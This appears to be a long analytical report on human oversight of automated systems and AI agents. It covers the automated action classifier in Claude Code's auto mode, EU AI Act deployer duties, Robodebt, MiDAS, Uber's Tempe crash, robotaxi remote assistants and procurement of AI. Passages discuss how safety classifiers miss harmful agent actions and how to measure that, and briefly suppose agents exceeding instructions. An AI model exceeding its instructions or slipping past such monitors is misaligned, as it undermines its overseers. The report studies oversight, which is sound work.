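If a model approves each action and people only set the rules, people are arguably still overseeing the agent, but at a higher level. Brokers don't inspect every order under the market access rule either. With auto mode, a customer can specify which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user. *Oversight Has a Capacity* supports handing decisions to a guard if the operator consents, limits the handover to certain categories of action and can revoke it.

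Defenders of this answer can add that approving each action by hand often provides no useful oversight. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person who keeps certifying actions they can't evaluate is only "a superficial actor" in the system. They propose better support for reviewers, but their argument applies equally to treating clicking to approve as proof of human control.

The other answer is that someone who writes a rule hasn't judged the case in which it applies. In auto mode's difficult cases, it is unclear whether the user's words cover the action, and the model decides what the user meant. It is also generous to say that people set the rules, since Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions and supplies more than 20 blocking rules, and a customer can start without adding anything. When an agent runs with no user present, repeated blocks end the process instead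 of bringing in a person.

People may not want to set rules that decide in advance what an agent can do. In another group of Yan's experiment, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. The share of excessive actions they then blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group without rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran, participants had approved 133. Some of the gap between the groups may come from differences in who was in them, because Yan assigned all of the later recruits to the group with rules.

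Both answers are partly right, but oversight includes monitoring an agent and being able to stop it. A company that switches on auto mode and never examines what the classifier allowed has a good automated safeguard but very little human oversight. People can still oversee the system without approving each step if they check the allowed actions, change the rules when the classifier wrongly allows one, and can shut the agents down.

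Random checks are a slow way to measure how often the classifier misses harmful actions when harm is rare. If one in 1,000 of the actions it allows is harmful, a reviewer needs to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. Planting harmful actions in a test environment takes much less work. If the classifier misses about a tenth of them, 100 planted actions are enough to measure its miss rate to within roughly six percentage points, provided they resemble the harm the company faces.

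## What staff, time and money buy

In the first section's capacity model, extra reviewers raise coverage but not the catch rate. An employer setting a budget also needs to know whether more time, more training or a second reviewer on the same action helps stop more of the harmful actions that reviewers see.

### What European law expects deployers to provide

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between developers and deployers. Article 14 applies mainly to the developer, who must build the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk,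 and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The Act doesn't specify how many people or how much time is "necessary", and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. For biometric identification, however, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations*. For other systems, a company with 600 actions an hour to review could claim to comply whether it had three reviewers or 27. According to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

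The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system, under the European Commission's earlier timetable. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text, which keeps the same wording on competence, training, authority and support.

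When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost the deployer about €5,000 to €8,000 a year in staff time. According to DataGuidance, a study for the Commission put the total yearly cost of compliance for an average AI product at about €30,000, or 17% of the investment in it. SQ Magazine puts the human oversight share at €7,764.

At €40 an hour, the estimated €8,000 a year for oversight buys 200 hours of a reviewer's time, which is less than an hour per working day. That is enough for 6,000 two-minute reviews, but the invented fleet in the first section performs 6,000 consequential actions in ten hours. The estimate is older than today's agents, so it is a poor guide to what they need. CEPS (2021), the think tank that made the estimate, also put the upkeep of a quality management system, the procedures and records that a developer uses to control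 its product, at €71,400 a year. That is about nine times the figure for oversight, though CEPS notes that only a company without such a system would pay the full cost.

### Governments and an insurer that cut the checking

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to find people who had supposedly received too much welfare. It took a person's annual income from tax records and, if the person didn't supply payslips, spread it evenly over the year. Someone who worked for six months and correctly claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned money while on benefits, and would get a bill.

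Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. The scheme left that work to the recipients, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government expected to save well over A$1 billion. In 2021, a Federal Court judge who approved a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

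Cutting human checks removed the staff who might have found the real payslips, and it let the error of averaging a person's income reach hundreds of thousands of people. The cut did not create that error, since staff had sometimes averaged incomes by hand, which was just as wrong. Rehiring the staff would have achieved little if managers had told them to accept the averages.

Michigan's unemployment agency provides something closer to a comparison. From October 2013 to August 2015 its MiDAS software accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without any employee looking at the case. By press accounts, the agency shed about 400 workers, roughly a third of its staff, around the time it introduced the software. It later reviewed its findings of fraud from that period:

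| How the agency reached the finding | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high when an employee was involved, but some of that gap probably reflects differences between the two groups of cases. The software often decided alone because the claimant had not answered a questionnaire, and the agency's figures don't show how much of the gap this explains. Having an employee involved was still a weak safeguard, since 44% of those accusations were wrong. The loss of human review probably contributed to the harm, but so did rules that treated silence or a discrepancy as fraud.

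In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas two minutes per claim would have taken 10,000 hours. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. The figures come from company documents that reporters obtained, and they don't show how many denials were wrong.

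### Uber's second operator

Investigators left a far better record of the 2018 crash in Tempe, one of Elish's examples of a moral crumple zone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and had not touched the car's monitoring screen in the 19 minutes before the crash.

Uber's test cars used to carry two people. The driver watched the road, while the other person, with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had fitted a tablet that made the notes simpler to enter, and it told investigators that the change allowed it to increase the number of test cars. The NTSB doesn't say how much money this saved.

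The driver was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and probably could have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

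The NTSB considered the second operator another chance to spot a hazard and a reminder to the driver to do her job. It concluded that removing the second operator took away a layer of protection and made Uber's poor supervision of its drivers more harmful. But the NTSB didn't list the missing operator separately in its statement of probable cause. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment, inadequate supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

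The cut probably made the crash more likely, since someone with a colleague in the next seat is unlikely to watch television for 39 minutes. It is less certain that a second person would have prevented the crash. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. The study differs from the crash, though, because its crews shared one task and none of their members was watching television.

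Uber had also neglected cheaper safeguards. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and when they did, it was usually after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this driver's recordings before the crash.

The driver had completed a three-week course that covered jaywalking pedestrians and had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times, so lack of training was not an obvious problem. The NTSB notes that people are worse at detecting failures when an automated system rarely fails, so those uneventful trips may have made her less careful.

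The car's built-in automatic braking might have done more than a second employee. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and the braking avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had switched it off because its radar could interfere with Uber's and because the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. After the crash, engineers at Uber and Volvo solved both problems before testing resumed that December.

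Uber also brought back the second operator, limited time at the wheel to four hours a shift, lowered the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. Because Uber changed all of this at once, its later safety record can't show what the second operator contributed.

### Robotaxis and their remote assistants

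Companies that run driverless cars now employ far fewer people per vehicle. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about the remote staff who help when a vehicle can't handle a situation. In the published replies, Waymo gave a headcount, but Aurora (2026) and the other five companies did not.

Waymo (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The number of cars on the road per assistant must be somewhat lower, since some cars are parked or charging, but Waymo told the senator that its real operator-to-vehicle ratios are confidential. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of work a week. That is less than two minutes for each of the week's 400,000 rides, including the time assistants spend waiting for a request.

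One person can't watch 43 cars at once, so Waymo's assistants respond to requests for help instead of monitoring every car. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around. An assistant suggests what to do, and the car's software decides whether to follow the suggestion. Waymo says that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before the assistant answers. This approach needs fewer staff than constant monitoring, but it depends on the software detecting when it needs help. If the software misjudges a situation with high confidence, it won't send a request.

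The remote assistants can be wrong too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo and the other companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but the software in this car failed to do so. Extra staff would have helped only if the assistant had been rushed, and nothing in the report indicates that.

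Four of the replies do show how much rest companies allow.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, for three or four days in a row | Lunch and additional breaks |
| May Mobility | About 8 hours | 10 minutes after every 75 minutes of work, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Waymo | About 9 hours | Assistants can log out when they are tired |

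Comparing errors early and late in a shift would help show whether the shorter shifts and fixed breaks are worth their cost. No company gave the senator those figures, and all seven refused to say how often their assistants step in. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance that would require them to. To protect its staff from overload, Zoox says it tracks how busy they are and, if necessary, calls in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reid and colleagues recommend much the same rule for deployers of AI agents.

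Waymo's safety record is good despite the thin staffing. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) reports an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Those drivers include reckless and drunk ones, so the comparison uses a low standard. The result is also weak evidence about the assistants, because Waymo's software drives and handles emergencies without them.

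Comparing companies by their staffing could make oversight look harmful. All of Tesla's robotaxis in California still have a safety driver, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, while Waymo's have none. If Tesla's cars turned out to crash more, it would be a mistake to blame the safety drivers. Companies use more people where they trust the software less, so a company with more staff can have a worse safety record even if every employee makes its cars safer.

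### Richer hospitals and smaller test offices

American hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to evaluate predictive models on their own patients' data, as were hospitals that had developed their own models. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports this from a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, such as software that estimates which patients will deteriorate. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had evaluated it for bias.

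A grant to a poor hospital might not produce the same evaluations, because a richer hospital may also have data scientists, better records and managers who are already interested in AI. In the 2024 edition of the survey, about four in five hospitals that used predictive AI reported evaluating its accuracy, according to a brief from the US health department. Hospitals can evidently start checking quite quickly. But a hospital can report evaluating its models without having found or fixed any errors.

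In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests of weapons and other military systems to be cut from about 94 staff to 46. He expected this to save more than $300 million a year. The savings appear in the next budget, but a flaw that the office would have found may not show up until troops use the equipment. Even then, it will be hard to prove that a larger office would have caught it.

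Lack of expertise may limit the government as much as lack of staff. At the conference where an Agriculture Department official called a human in the loop "untenable", Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, said the government doesn't have enough oversight or ability to understand what AI is doing. According to FedScoop, he said it also needs people with "the expertise and the capability to say, 'that's not right.'"

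### Experiments with time, training and incentives

Experiments can separate the effect of resources from the other characteristics of well-funded organisations, but most use students or online volunteers and tasks much simpler than supervising an agent.

More time helps, at least when people have very little of it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues varied how long participants had to decide after seeing an AI's prediction. Participants with more time were less likely to follow wrong predictions. The first section's evidence on patent examiners, which comes from real work, supports the same conclusion. Neither result suggests that doubling an already generous amount of time would help much.

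How people use the time matters too. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. They worked best for people who enjoy thinking hard. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an employer who measures reviewers' satisfaction might remove the features that make them more accurate.

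In the most relevant experiment on incentives, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Accountability and automation bias*, 2000) told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance, and others that they would have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer of the errors that come from trusting automation too much. Holding reviewers accountable costs an employer little, but it can easily turn into the blame that Elish describes, especially if the reviewer has too many decisions and too little information. It also doesn't always work, since Cigna's doctors signed their denials and evidently still did not read the claims.

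Training has had mixed results. In the experiment with two-person crews, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no better at noticing problems that the automation had failed to report. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained people to run a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, but they still did not check everything they should have. Uber's driver had practised for road hazards, which is different from practising for software mistakes.

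Hiring people with more experience helps, but they are expensive and still make many mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. The experiment could randomise the suggestions but not experience, so part of the gap between groups may come from who stays in the profession.

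People also tend to miss things they rarely see, and a deployer can address this by planting errors for reviewers to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, and most failed. But after a short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback, people kept finding targets when they became rare again. These participants had no automated advice, and looking for a hammer is easier than judging whether an agent has exceeded its instructions, so a deployer would have to check that the method works for its own reviewers.

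Planted errors also take up reviewers' time. The three reviewers behind the filter in the first section's example are already busy for 120 of their combined 135 minutes an hour. Adding three planted errors an hour brings that to 126. The factor that determines the average wait rises from 8 to 14, so more reviews will come too late if the agents don't wait for approval. A fourth reviewer would lower the factor to about 2.3, even with the planted errors. The extra salary pays for time to practise without letting real requests pile up, though it doesn't make anyone more perceptive.

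## How buying decisions reach the safety features of deployed AI

An additional reviewer can use only the controls the product offers. If the agent has no stop button, or its log omits half of its actions, extra staff time achieves much less. On the institutional view, buyers can fix this too. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, calls procurement "the first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector".

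Buyers can certainly write demanding contracts. It is harder to show that the contracts change the software.

### Four steps from a purchase to an outcome

Anyone who claims that a purchase made an AI system safer has to establish four things:

1. Decision: the buyer required, chose, configured or refused something.
2. Difference: the safety features of the product in use differed from what they would otherwise have been.
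3. Cause: the buyer's decision produced the difference, rather than a law, an accident or the developer's own plans.
4. Outcome: fewer harmful actions took effect, or people reversed more of them.

Suppose a city's contract requires an agent to wait for a clerk's approval before it sends a letter to a resident. The signed contract proves that the city required this step. To establish whether the requirement changed the agent's behavior, someone has to watch the running agent and confirm that it waits, then check whether it also waits in cities without the clause. If it waits there too, the developer probably added the approval step for everyone. The step does nothing for residents if the clerk approves every letter without reading it.

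Counting the contracts that include the clause overstates its effect, because the losses at each step multiply. Suppose 100 cities adopt the clause, vendors comply in 60 of them, and half of those 60 would have had the gate anyway. The clause then adds a gate in 30 cities. If clerks there catch half of the wrong letters, and all 100 cities produce about the same number of them, the clause stops 15% of the total.

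A purchase can affect a safety feature by several routes, and in some of them the buyer does very little.

| Route | What the buyer does | How a safety feature can change |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Lists requirements and scores the bids | Products without the feature lose points or drop out |
| Contract clause | Writes in a duty, such as allowing audits | The vendor has to provide the feature or break the contract |
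| Plan and price | Chooses what to pay for | A cheaper plan may lack the feature, or using it may cost extra |
| Default setting | Often nothing | The feature is on or off until someone changes it |
| Administrator control | Chooses one setting for the organisation | Staff no longer each choose their own |
| Renewal or update | Keeps paying | New AI functions arrive under the old terms |

### Tenders and the ways around them

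For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build their own AI, so they depended on vendors for any controls.

In a full tender, the city publishes a request for proposals, employees score the bids, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. One procurement specialist showed the researchers how ten evaluators had scored each bidder from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. A stop control can affect the result only if it is a scoring criterion or a minimum requirement. The cities usually judged software on security, ease of use, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers did not typically ask whether a product had been tested in conditions like their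 city's, because they assumed that ordinary software does what its programmers intended.

Timing makes this worse because the cities had to sign a contract before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. Several employees regretted the terms after harm appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

Governments acquire many AI tools without a tender. Employees can buy cheap tools with a government purchasing card, use free ones, accept donations, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. In some cities the IT department doesn't learn about a small purchase until afterwards. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how the software company Palantir gave New Orleans a predictive policing system. Because the system was free, it did not trigger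 the usual checks. Key officials and council members did not know about it, and the public found out in 2018.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI in these ways. They didn't count purchases, and they found their participants through personal contacts, which tilted the sample towards large cities, so "most" is an informed impression. The conclusion matters even if the true share is a third, because someone who pays with a purchasing card accepts the vendor's standard terms, and those terms don't include the carefully drafted model clause.

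A procurement director told the researchers that spending thresholds are meant to "triage risk" by dollar value. Price is a tolerable guide to risk for purchases such as school buses, but an agent's risk depends mainly on what it can access. A $20 subscription connected to a city's email could do more damage than an expensive system that only drafts reports. Price is an even worse guide when vendors discount heavily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they offered federal agencies their tools for $1. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, calls the deal a false bargain.

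Some buyers have rejected AI products that concerned them. In a city that required a review of every AI purchase, an IT director refused to buy from a vendor that told her basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". Another city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Each decision fairly clearly kept a product out of use in one city's government, but the vendor could still sell the same product to other cities.

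A third city came closer to an improvement. A drone vendor was open about where its technology performed badly, and the city wrote its rules of use to keep the drones out of those environments, though the drones themselves did not change. Elsewhere, employees who reviewed AI had no power to stop a purchase, and many deals went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

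### What vendors tell their customers

Buyers can't tell whether a feature has changed if they can't see it. Vendors refused to tell some cities whether they would train models on city data, whether the training data contained copyrighted material, or how accurate the system was for different demographic groups, often saying that this information was intellectual property. They also frequently provided no performance evaluations after deployment, so one city had to invent its own measures of whether its gunshot detector worked.

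Some of the gaps were on the buyer's side. One city bought a chatbot without anyone raising the risk that it would give residents false information. A privacy specialist in another city knew to ask for performance figures but not how to judge them: "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Vendors generally volunteered little, so cities that didn't know what to ask learned less.

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies that the city of San José launched in 2023, tries to solve this with a standard form called the AI FactSheet. The form asks vendors 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, testing and governance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

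Vendors described the purpose of their products well but were much worse at showing that the products work. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. Vendors that did report results had used their own private data, as with one claim of "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city can't compare that figure with, say, a rival's 85% on different questions.

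When asked about algorithmic bias, one vendor replied that it manages the problem through "a mandatory human review process". This could mean a trained specialist with an hour per case or a clerk with ten seconds. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that buyers follow up on such answers by asking who reviews what, and how.

Vendors have reasons to be vague. The coalition publishes many of the forms, so small companies use them to attract customers. Competitors may also be able to get answers given to a public agency through public records laws, and one vendor said its methods were its "edge". Other vendors build on a model from a company such as OpenAI and don't know what data went into it, and a stricter form would not help them find out.

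Kim and Kesari propose that states require a fact sheet before they award or renew a contract, under the principle "no test, no renewal". To keep a customer, a vendor might then share test results it would prefer to withhold. But it could just as easily fill in the form with 23 polished paragraphs instead of test results, and the coalition's own reviewers mostly check whether a form is complete, leaving each government to judge the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues would combine the forms with independent audits, pilots and tests. Buyers of agents can run some easy tests, such as pressing "stop" halfway through a trial task to see whether the agent stops.

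Kuehnert and colleagues studied the forms at one point in time, so they can't show whether products improved after agencies started requesting them. Their closest evidence is an agency employee's account of a vendor that felt safe enough to give imperfect answers. The researchers say the exchange let the two sides keep improving the system, but they don't describe what changed or whether the changes were related to safety.

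Buyers who can't change a product have to work around it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines vendor-controlled software that schools use to identify students at risk. It argues that the purchasing arrangement determines in advance which fairness fixes a school can try, and it finds that these fixes work worst for the students who are least represented in the data. Similarly, a company that buys an agent without usable logs can add a filter around it but may never learn why the agent did something.

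### What state contracts contain

Kim and Kesari identified over 1,000 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They then coded 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts by subject.

| Type of provision | Share | Approximate number | Average per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate, such as clauses on liability | 77% | 2,904 | 13.5 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 200 | 0.9 |
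| Cybersecurity, such as encryption and access controls | 3.0% | 113 | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 91 | 0.4 |

Kim and Kesari conclude that these contracts overwhelmingly lack provisions for transparency, fairness and accountability. The percentages don't quite establish this, because the last two columns, calculated from their totals, show nearly one transparency provision per contract. Those provisions could be spread across almost every contract or concentrated in a minority, leaving most with none. The share of contracts with at least one such clause would distinguish these cases, but Kim and Kesari don't report it. A high share of boilerplate isn't alarming in itself, since any contract needs a lot of it and one well-written clause can be enough to secure access to an agent's logs.

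Kim and Kesari also coded only what the contracts require. They did not inspect the deployed systems, so their evidence covers buying decisions but not the systems' actual safety features. None of the categories they report is specifically about approval gates or stop controls. Where a contract gives an agency the right to audit, that doesn't show that the agency used it.

Kim and Kesari argue that missing contract clauses cause harm. Their main example is MiDAS, Michigan's error-prone fraud-detection software. The contract had no meaningful provisions for transparency, bias testing or independent audits, and they think such provisions could have exposed the errors earlier. This is plausible, since an outside auditor who checked even 50 accusations would probably have noticed that most were wrong. But an audit would have protected people only if managers had been willing to stop treating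 an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

Kim and Kesari also use a national dataset of 621 state contracts compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. The average contract ran for seven years. A developer may replace an agent's underlying model many times in that period, so a clause that describes a particular model would soon be obsolete. It would last longer if it described a function instead, such as an administrator's ability to stop any single agent within a minute.

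More than four in five of those contracts went through one cooperative purchasing programme, NASPO ValuePoint, in which a lead state negotiates terms that other governments can adopt. A good clause in the lead state's contract could therefore reach dozens of buyers at little extra cost, but a bad clause or an omission spreads just as easily. Sharing terms also saves negotiating time. If 30 governments would each need 40 hours to negotiate a clause on agent logs, having one of them do it for all would save 1,160 hours.

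Buyers can choose from several sets of ready-made clauses. The GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement requires a vendor to plan for AI incidents, fix them when they happen, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied mostly planned to pick out the parts of it they cared about. The European Union has model clauses for different levels of risk. Kim and Kesari call these clauses a proven template but don't name a product that changed because of them.

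### AI that arrives under an old contract

Buyers sometimes acquire AI without choosing it. City employees described vendors adding AI to software the city already paid for, occasionally with no way to refuse it. Several employees had trouble turning off AI features built into office software the city couldn't do without. Kim and Kesari find that states also acquire AI when they renew broader technology contracts that now include it.

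A procurement contract may not cover an AI agent that the vendor adds later. For example, a city may have negotiated careful terms for a document editor in 2022, and by 2026 the editor includes an agent that can search files and send messages. The city never evaluated that agent in a tender, and the old contract has no rules on approval or logging. The city also has less leverage now, because switching would mean moving thousands of employees to different software.

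The terms can also depend on which plan the customer bought. An opinion article in the Observer claims that GitHub, a platform for storing code, changed its training terms in early 2026, and that organisations on cheaper plans then found their private data was being used to train models. The article gives no source, and the example concerns data rather than human oversight, but it illustrates how an update can change a customer's protection while the product keeps its name.

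A buyer could ask for a clause that keeps new AI functions off until an administrator enables them. The clause would be most useful in the large software contracts where cities have the least bargaining power, which is a reason for cities to negotiate it jointly.

### Plan, price and default settings

During 2026, Claude Code customers got its automated reviewer, auto mode, at different times and on different terms depending on their plan.

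| Date in 2026 | What changed | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| March | Auto mode became available as a preview | Team plan |
| End of May | It became available with two models, if the customer changed a setting | Customers using Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms |
| 11 July | These customers no longer had to change that setting first | The same cloud customers |
| 7 August | Anthropic stopped charging for the extra computing it uses | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
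| 14 August | It became the default for new sessions | Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week | Pro, Max and Team plans |

The March and May entries come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* and the company's release notes. The July entry comes from *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock*, a blog post by the consultancy Classmethod, which also found that auto mode was available with some models but not others. A company that picks a model for its price could lose the automated reviewer without realising it.

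In mid-August, a developer on a Team plan started with a classifier checking each action, while one on an Enterprise plan started with permission prompts unless somebody had chosen otherwise. Anthropic said it was giving Enterprise administrators time to review the change and planned to make auto mode their default within about a month. In a notice dated 22 October, it still promised to email them before that happened. This suggests the switch was late, although the notice covers several apps and does not single out Claude Code. The notice also does not mention the cloud platforms, where users still had to opt in to auto mode in August.

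Cautious large customers can delay safety features as well as demand them. If Anthropic is right that auto mode stops far more dangerous commands than people do, the customers with the most elaborate purchasing processes were among the last to get the safer default, although they could have turned it on themselves. They may have had good reasons to wait, such as testing the classifier on their own systems or needing a person's approval for legal reasons.

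The charge is a smaller matter, but it could influence a budget holder. Anthropic says the classifier uses a small number of extra tokens (the units of text by which it bills) for each action. At the customer-support company whose Claude Code bill reached $856 per developer a month, a 2% increase (an invented figure) would add about $103,000 a year for 500 developers. That is cheap compared with hiring reviewers, but it is visible on the bill, and developers can avoid it by turning off permission checks. Vendors could also charge extra for logs or audit tools, as Microsoft once did for some of its security logs, and a buyer who compares only headline prices might then choose the plan without them.

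Anthropic hasn't published how many customers switched because of the lower price or the new default. Even with those figures, the two effects would be hard to separate because both changes reached mostly the same plans within a week. Enterprise customers would be a useful comparison group for the combined effect, but they differ from small teams in many other ways.

Administrator controls provide better evidence of cause. An administrator can set a default for a whole organisation or disable auto mode entirely. The health company Garner Health used these controls to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, which directly explains why their sessions started in auto mode. In organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical data, Anthropic's built-in auto default doesn't apply, and sessions start with manual approval unless another setting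 changes this. The law gives these customers a reason to choose that configuration, and their choice affects the safety feature.

There is much less evidence on outcomes. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, which sells payroll software, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one blocked action. Some would have been harmful and some were probably false alarms, but the figure doesn't separate them. Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. That figure measures output rather than safety, and busy developers may be more likely to choose auto mode. Showing that Garner Health's decision made its work safer would require comparing harmful actions before and after the change, or between teams with different settings.

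### What developers disclose about agents

Buyers can start comparing products using published information, but there isn't much of it. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing, on each of 30 agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information on one. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results.

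Enterprise agents were the least documented, with information missing for 66% of their entries, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. If professional buyers forced developers to be open, one might expect enterprise agents to be the best documented. But enterprise vendors may share more in private, under confidentiality agreements, than they publish. The chat products also come disproportionately from large AI companies that publish safety reports for reasons other than buyer pressure. The pattern therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that buyers have influence.

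By contrast, 25 of the 30 agents have a documented compliance standard, typically a security certificate such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies rely on such certificates as a shortcut when they evaluate vendors. Vendors seem to supply what buyers routinely check, which is the best hint in the index that purchasing matters. But these certificates cover how a company manages security in general, so a vendor can hold all of them and still sell an agent that deletes the wrong files.

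The index also shows that developers leave many safety decisions to the deployer. Platforms for building business agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules, so two customers with the same contract can run very different systems. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents have documented options for setting up guardrails but no documented sandboxing. On some enterprise platforms, customers can't stop a single agent and must either stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager with 50 agents might hesitate to stop them all when only one is behaving strangely, so a tender should specify a stop control for each agent.

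Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, and only four of the 30 companies gave them substantive comments. Readers also cannot use the index to see whether features improved as companies bought more agents, because the previous edition, from 2024, had different criteria for including agents and recorded different information.

### Getting beyond the signed contract

The research described here on tenders, clauses and fact sheets shows what buyers decided but very little about what happened to the product afterwards. The cities' refusals and the administrators' settings do show that a buyer's decision had an effect, but only for one customer at a time. None of the research measures whether fewer harmful actions got through.

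Researchers could use cooperative purchasing to test whether contract clauses change the safety features of deployed agents. When a lead state adds a clause on agents, every government that uses its contract gets the clause at about the same time, while governments using other contracts do not. Researchers could inspect agents in both groups before and after the change to see whether the approval gate is on, the log includes every action, and the stop control works. If 30% of agents had a working approval gate without the clause and 60% had one with it, a sample of about 40 agents in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

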